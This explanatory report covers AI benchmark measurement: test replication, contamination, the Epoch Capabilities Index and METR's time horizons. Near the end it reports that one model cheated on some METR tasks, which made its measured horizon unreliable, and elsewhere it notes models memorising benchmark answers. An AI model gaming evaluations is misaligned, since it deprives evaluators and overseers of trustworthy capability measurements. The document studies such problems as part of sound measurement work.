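Researchers can check directly whether scores on an old test are inflated by making a second version with new items, following the original method as closely as they can, and running the same models on both. If the new version is equally hard, a lower score on it suggests that models or their designers had adapted to the original items.

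In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues made a copy of the object recognition test ImageNet, called ImageNetV2. They gathered 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr, as the original team had done, and asked crowd workers whether each picture matched its label. They then chose pictures on which workers agreed about as often as on the original ones. The models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the copy than on the original.

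Evidence suggested that overfitting did not cause the drop, even though designers had competed on the same pictures for years. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new pictures, and the better ones lost slightly less. If designers had adapted their models to the old pictures, the latest models should have lost the most. When Recht and colleagues instead chose pictures on which workers agreed more often, scores rose by about 14 points, to slightly above those on the original test. A small change in how people select pictures could account for the entire drop.

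Engstrom and colleagues explained much of the drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only a few workers had judged each picture, so some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck and entered the copy as if they were clear. This made the copy harder than the original, even though a careful team had set out to reproduce it. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues put the unexplained drop at about 3.6 points instead of 11.7.

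For language models, the main worry is contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new set, GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems written by people without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

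In the final version of the paper, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, compared with up to 13 in the first version. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to lose more, which is evidence that contamination was part of the cause, but the relationship was loose. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen, so their old scores exaggerated an ability they did have.

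The two studies show why a copy of a test needs its own check on difficulty. GSM1k had human solving rates for both sets, and the strong models provided a further check, since they would also have lost points if the new problems were harder. ARC-AGI-2 would be a good candidate for a similar copy because ARC Prize has human results for every hidden puzzle. A hundred new puzzles that are as hard for people, written without reference to the hidden set, would help show how much of the 95.8 percent depends on adaptation to that set. They would not detect training on the general style of puzzle, because they would share that style.

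Newer projects regularly collect new tasks instead of making a single copy of a test. SWE-rebench, introduced by Badertdinov and colleagues in 2025, automatically collects recent programming tasks from GitHub. Its results suggest that contamination had raised some models' scores on the older SWE-bench Verified. Score changes between batches, like those on MathArena, may also come from differences in task difficulty.

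### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, was a corrected version of SWE-bench, an older test in which some tasks were impossible as described. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review a sample of its tasks and published 500 that passed. Companies then used the set to advertise nearly every new model.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious defects in 59.4 percent of them. Some automatic checks tested for details that were not in the task description, so they rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce the original programmers' fixes, or specific details of the tasks, from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with some private tasks.

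Defective checks lower scores by making good models fail, while remembered fixes raise scores by letting a model pass without finding the bug itself. Of the 500 tasks, 82 are defective, so a model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84 percent. The best score in the AI Index for February 2026 was 76.8 percent, already close to that limit. To score higher, a model would increasingly have had to guess or remember what the defective checks required.

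The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that models often failed, where defects are most likely to turn up, so it can't be extended to the other 362. Some of those may also be faulty, but an audit of failures won't find checks that are so lenient they let wrong solutions pass.

### Repairing a series

Correcting the answer key is the easiest remedy, and it can leave a baseline usable if somebody has kept the models' original answers. An assessor can then rescore the old and new answers with the corrected key, or drop the faulty items from both. If only the old total survives, scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable. A model might gain ten points in the new edition just because answers that were wrongly rejected are now marked correct.

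Contamination is harder to repair, because rescoring can't remove what a model has memorised. New items are the better choice, and organisers can check their difficulty by testing them on people or older models. Secret items can be used for longer, but organisers have to limit how many scores they give out, and outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. ARC Prize partly solves this by keeping one hidden set for competitions and another for commercial models, whose developers' computers receive the games during a test.

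Running old models on the new test works only if some of its items are easy enough for them to solve and testers can still get the models. The December 2024 preview of o3 was never released, so nobody outside OpenAI can try it on the games. Testers also lose access to commercial models when developers withdraw them.

Competition entries last longer because ARC Prize requires winners to publish their systems, and Faisal notes that this year's can run offline. The 2020 winner was still available for the second version five years later. But a program built for grids can't play a game, so the best anchor for ARC-AGI-4 would be a general model with open weights and a simple, published setup. ARC Prize, which hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, could run several such models on all four versions before it retires the old ones.

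## Putting many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Linking two versions of ARC-AGI is hard because few models have informative scores on both. But across AI, models have been tested on dozens of benchmarks in many combinations, and each model tested on two benchmarks helps to link them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used these overlaps to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The five researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

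### One curve for every test

The method gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where e is the constant 2.718. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. It approaches 100 percent as capability rises above difficulty, and zero as capability falls below it. The slope determines how quickly this happens. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them can soon do nearly all. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow one.

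School testing programmes use the same logistic curve for single questions, an approach called item response theory. Ho and colleagues apply the curve to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. A drawback they acknowledge is that splitting a benchmark in half and reporting the halves separately would make its questions count twice as much.

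A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the reported ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates or figures for computing power, so any rise in capability over time comes from the reported scores.

The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula therefore predicts scores on WinoGrande of 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5.

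### Three models and two tests

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

With a slope of 1, capability minus difficulty equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. A's 50 percent on the old test puts it at 0, and B's 88 percent puts it at 2. B scored 27 percent on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be one unit above B, at 3. C's 73 percent on the new test puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts two scores that nobody has measured, about 5 percent for A on the new test and 98 percent for C on the old one.

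The comparison between A and C depends on B. Suppose B had seen some of the old test's answers in training and would otherwise have scored 82 percent. Its capability would then be 1.5, the new test's difficulty 2.5 and C's capability 3.5. The six-point error in B's score would have raised C's estimated capability by half a unit, even though C never took the old test. If a poor test setup had instead lowered B's results by half a unit on both tests, the errors would have cancelled, because only the difference between B's two results matters.

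Errors in a score change the capability estimate more near the top of a test, so a nearly saturated test makes a poor link. If B's score on the old test is corrected from 98 to 96 percent, its estimated capability falls by 0.7 units. A correction from 52 to 50 percent lowers it by only 0.08.

Using more models in B's position partly cancels out random errors, but not errors that those models share. If most of them had seen the old test in training, they would all push C upwards.

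The example also assumes the slopes are known. If the new test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C at 3 instead of 4, and two results on that test aren't enough to determine which slope is right. The real calculation needs results from many models on each test and many tests for each model, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

### The trend from 2023 to 2025

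The remaining data consist of 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with consistent setups. It took the other scores from outside sources, whose setups vary, and used the highest when a model had several scores on the same benchmark.

Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 random selections of benchmarks and got a median of 0.54, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks.

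They also checked whether developers had inflated it by tuning their models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others, a gap equal to between two and three months of progress at the average pace. The difference could be due to chance, but the check can't rule out a moderate effect, because it compared only nine benchmarks with ten others and a published score is a crude sign of tuning.

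Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it predicted scores about as well. But gains near the top of a test count for much more on the S-curve than on the straight line, so distances based on those scores depend partly on which curve the researcher chooses.

A long series can also help to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training computation within three families of Llama, Meta's openly available language models, and attributed the progress that computation did not explain to better methods. On their central estimate, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. But estimates from the three families ranged from almost no reduction to a fiftyfold one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

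### Has progress sped up?

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of record-setting models, with the point where the lines met also determined by the fit. Their threshold for an acceleration was a later line more than twice as steep as the earlier one. The lines met in the spring of 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold.

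Ho and colleagues tried this test on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. But when the simulated models improved at a constant pace, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. A ratio just under 2 is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, and they recommend the test only as a way to flag changes for further investigation.

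Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides much better evidence. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models and compared how well each predicted later models. It did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, a coding test called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Progress had sped up on all except WeirdML. Separate lines for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and for other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models.

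The three positive results are not independent, since the mathematics index shares several tests with the main one. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks. WeirdML is weak evidence against an acceleration, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

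### How the public index fixes its scale

The public index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gets 130 and GPT-5 always gets 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation now produces a range of plausible values for every model. Epoch publishes the average of these values as the model's score, with a 90 percent interval around it. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an index score, because results near either end reveal little about its capability.

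Epoch illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its score from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but the leading models pass through its useful range much sooner.

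The anchors make it possible to convert the paper's trend into index points. Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Twenty index points therefore correspond to 0.84 of the paper's units, and the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. If the anchor is instead the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which the paper puts at 1.97, the trend is about 16 points a year.

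In September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee gives it an index score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend. The conversion is rough because Epoch has changed its benchmarks and statistical method since the paper.

### Why published scores move

Epoch recalculates all scores together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change without any new result for that model. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that these shifts may be slight. But the two anchor models' scores are fixed, so any change in the estimated distance between them changes other models' scores instead.

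Suppose the calculation puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.0 on its internal scale, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a newer model at 3.8. The distance of 1.0 between the anchors equals 20 index points, so the newer model scores 166. Then a new benchmark result lowers the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.9. GPT-5 still scores 150 by definition, but 20 points now equal a distance of 0.9, so the newer model's score rises to 170. Such a correction changes a model's score more when the model is further from the anchors.

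Published scores do change. Lee gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In the October 23 issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 and describe it as tied with Fable 5.1. Fable had therefore gained about two points in a few weeks. New results for Fable, new results for other models or a change in the method could each explain the rise.

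Two points are about a month and a half of progress at the recent pace. A difference that small hardly matters for a comparison over several years, but it can reverse the order of the leading models. Anyone who uses the index as a baseline should take the old and new scores from the same edition, rather than compare a score published in 2025 with one published in 2026.

The index also covers only a short period. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that it excluded models from before 2023. Epoch could have used older models and their benchmark results to show how well the method works when an entire generation of benchmarks saturates. For its 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch added a result for GPT-3.5, which extended the series back to March 2022, but a single model connects the index only weakly to the earlier period.

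### The resets of Artificial Analysis's index

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, handles new benchmarks differently. Its index is a weighted average of test scores, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the leading models had improved a great deal.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, counted three named versions of this index since 2024 and at least five other resets that did not change its name. When they compared the same models' scores before and after each reset, the typical new score was between 56 and 88 percent of the old one. A model with 60 points could therefore drop to between 34 and 53 after a reset.

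Resets keep the index useful for choosing a model today, because the hard tests still separate the best models. But the published numbers can't serve as a baseline unless someone corrects for the resets. Zhang and colleagues did this by using the models listed both before and after each reset to estimate how much the scale had changed.

They also built a separate scale from the individual test results, much as Ho and colleagues had. When a test's scores shifted noticeably for most models between two dates, they treated it as a new test from then on. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has results on 17 tests from 2024 to 2026, so it serves as model B in the example above. Their two scales rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

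### One ability or several?

All these scales use a single number to describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues call this an oversimplification, but the number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explains an average of 81 percent of the variation between models.

The prediction errors differ by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Because the index is a single number, it averages out these strengths and weaknesses.

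Epoch therefore also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first overall, scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

These separate scores can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in programming. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in each domain too. The gain between those two models is therefore 20 points in every subject by definition, even if the real gain was twice as large in one subject as in another. The scores can only show whether a model is unusually good or bad at a subject for its general level.

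*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested a similar scale more strictly. It studied how fast the price of AI falls when quality stays the same, and measured quality with a scale built from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks served as anchors between older and newer models. Of the nine anchors that Zhu could check, six gave different results for models released in different years, even when the models had equal estimated capability. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

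Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them did. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the price of AI at constant quality fell by about 59 percent a year with all ten anchors and by only 32 percent without the six. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for uncertainty in the estimates, the annual declines were 40 percent and 29 percent, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

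This result matters for measuring progress, because progress is also a distance on the scale. Two indices can rank the same model first and still give different estimates of how much better it is than its predecessor. But not every distance depended heavily on the suspect anchors. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about one and a half standard deviations from January 2025 to July 2026, with or without those anchors.

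Zhu's scale also correlates with Epoch's index at 0.93. This only weakly supports either one, because Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch's own collection. Zhu concludes that almost any competent measure would pass such a check, and that the data are too sparse to settle whether capability is one dimension or several.

Zhang and colleagues offer evidence from outside the tests that the single number captures something customers pay for. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model's share of revenue there halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to capability and multiplied this by how fast rival models were improving. The result is within a tenth of the rate at which a model actually loses its share.

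It captures much less in some uses than in others. In programming, which accounts for half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a leading model's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't fall. Translation customers may have been satisfied with older models, or may want something the tests don't measure.

### Adding people to the scale

The index has no human reference score, so a score of 166 doesn't show how a model compares with a person. A rebuilt version from August 2026 adds nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and not much better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The index can't fit both patterns on a single scale because its formula gives each test only one difficulty.

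Researchers can avoid the contradiction by leaving out the tests that people find easy, as the single-scale version of the rebuilt index does by excluding eight benchmarks. But this makes AI look stronger compared with people. Researchers can instead estimate several abilities for each test-taker. A version with four abilities was much better than the single-scale version at predicting scores that were not used to fit it.

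| Ability | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long tasks with tools | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because no leading model has taken them recently |

Only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, too few to produce a unique estimate of the four abilities without further assumptions. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family is probably better than the one before it. The second assumption is awkward in a measure of progress because it builds some improvement into the result. Even with both assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently and moved the forecast dates for AI overtaking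 them by months or years.

### Rating the questions first

ADeLe, the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimates difficulty from the questions rather than from models' results. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying a text is level 0, predicting where a ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

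A model's score on each scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so a score from 2025 stays the same when researchers test new models. This makes it a much more stable baseline than an index score. The score also has a concrete meaning, since on the scales for academic subjects, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

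Scores for 21 models show steady improvement on every group of scales. Wherever a comparison was possible, models overtook good students aged 13 and 14 in 2023 or 2024. But Claude models are missing, and all the questions are text only. No question is rated above level 5, so scores for the strongest models are extrapolated from questions that are too easy for them.

ADeLe moves part of the problem from the models to the rater. If a later assessor uses a different language model to rate new questions, the new rater may apply the same descriptions more strictly than the old one, which would be a panel effect. The assessor can check for this by having the new rater rate a sample of the old questions. A wrong rating is harder to notice in ADeLe than in Epoch's method, which automatically assigns a lower difficulty to a test that turns out to be easier than expected.

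### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch has also tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in a job, partly because many contain only tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train their models for the test. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65 percent.

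A month later, their successors were roughly tied at the top of the index but no longer tied on real work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

With so few tasks, a 17-point gap may not mean a broad difference. If there were again 11 tasks, the gap could appear if one model did two of them perfectly and the other failed both completely. People also graded the work, and the same grader can be stricter in one month than in another. The gap shows that equal index scores don't guarantee equal usefulness, but more tasks could narrow or even reverse it.

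The finding that every model fell short is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a difference of a few points between two models. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If an index is based mostly on benchmarks whose answers are easy to mark right or wrong, better statistics can't make it measure these weaknesses.

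## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people: METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, measures them in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A score of 166 on the Epoch index, by contrast, has meaning only within that index. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

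The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, but people often mistake it for the time the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues reported the first time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks that a computer can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take people a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

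The researchers first timed people doing the tasks. They hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR staff did the shortest tasks. Together they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable times.

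Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some tasks look too short, because the people who failed would have needed longer. In the largest group of tasks, only 286 of about 460 attempts gave a usable time. But the hired professionals were new to each project, so they were slower than someone who already knew the code. METR thinks its task lengths are, on balance, too long for an expert.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. The researchers fitted an S-curve to its successes and failures:

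chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon. The slope β determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. Epoch uses the same kind of curve but infers a test's difficulty from the scores of all the models. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people and fits each model separately, so a new model's results can't change an old model's horizon.

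Suppose a model succeeds in 77 percent of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 35 percent of its attempts at two-hour tasks. Its log odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 1.2 and −0.6. Two hours is three doublings of 15 minutes, so the log odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling. They reach zero, which means even odds, after two doublings, so the model's horizon is one hour. On the same curve, the model succeeds in 14 percent of its attempts at eight-hour tasks and 80 percent of its attempts at tasks of about 12 minutes. METR's actual calculation fits the curve to all the tasks at once and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

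A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for work that people rely on, so Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80 percent of the time. This 80 percent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the paper, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

The 50 percent also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who had it retry a failed two-hour job would therefore often waste money.

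### The baseline of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, it multiplied by about 3.3 each year, with a range of 2.8 to 4.4 across the interval. The 80 percent horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon, which is useful in a baseline for measuring progress. If the researchers happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would change much less.

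The first version of the study covered only models from 2023 and 2024. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but the researchers did not trust a trend from such a short period, so they decided to test older models too. Because those models failed at every task longer than a minute, the researchers wrote 66 short ones, without looking at how AI did on them, and gave the whole set to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The early part of the trend therefore comes from runs on the same tasks, so the researchers did not have to compare old published scores obtained with different test setups.

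GPT-2 can't process enough text to use the tools, so the researchers gave it a zero on all the longer tasks. This is reasonable because the much more capable GPT-3 also scored zero. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest available substitutes, which OpenAI advertises as equally good, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates.

A more serious weakness is that the early horizons depend almost entirely on the short tasks, which consist of making a single choice or filling in a few missing words. The longer tasks require planning and tool use, and success rates drop abruptly between the two kinds. But without the short tasks, models from 2023 onwards had a doubling time of 191 days, close enough to 212 days to suggest that the short tasks did not create the trend.

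### Whose hour?

Kwa and colleagues also timed people on a few real jobs from METR's own software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so a model with a one-hour horizon might manage only jobs that a maintainer finishes in 3 to 12 minutes.

The choice of which people to time hardly affects the trend as long as it stays the same. But if a later assessor timed maintainers instead of contractors, every horizon would shrink by a factor of 5 to 18. At the baseline's pace, that would look like losing 16 to 29 months of progress.

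Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 complications, such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these complications and none had more than eight, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional complication lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which supports the trend. But this comparison can't show how quickly AI is improving at work as messy as writing a research paper.

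### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording, scoring or estimated length of 53 others, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. It also moved the tests to different software. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

| Model | Horizon on the old set | Horizon on the revised set | Change |
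|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so no single change is alarming. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. Although neither model changed, GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old task set to 61 times as long on the revised one.

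The revision shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 in a year at the old rate and 6.9 at the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models again, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence that the revision did not change the long-term trend.

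To find out where the changes came from, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, much as NAEP had given the 1984 and 1986 reading tests in the same year. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the revised tasks, each of three models did about equally well with either version of the software. METR concludes that most of the changes come from the tasks and from chance, and little from the software.

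METR concedes that the revised set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new set better and accepts a small change in what the horizon measures. This is defensible, since the new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the other lengths. For anyone using a horizon from 2025 as a baseline, the same model's revised figure is the better one to compare with later horizons.

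### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of the revised tasks too. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction shortened some of them by up to 20 percent.

The note describes an experiment that shows how fragile such long horizons are. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve starts higher but falls faster, so it crosses 50 percent earlier. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

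The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. METR keeps most of its tasks secret to keep them out of training data, but about 15 percent are public. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects that the difference comes from a few tasks of a kind the model is particularly good at.

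The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might shorten the longest horizons by 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two in either direction.

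In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The task set was close to saturation just over a year after the first paper.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June because it cheated on some tasks, so its horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts. Metavert gives about 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The longest is 24 times the shortest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. Counting cheating as failure is the most natural rule for a test of useful work, but a model that cheated on a task may also have been able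 to do it honestly.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. The models designed AI tests, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

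Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but they also change the measure again. The same news report gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the March 2025 paper gave seven. Four months fits the revised trend since 2023. A reader who took it as the baseline could easily conclude that progress has not sped up since.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

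METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians from the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one whose shape the data determined.

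They found that the relation is close to a straight line for most lengths but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for AI than one that takes them three. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

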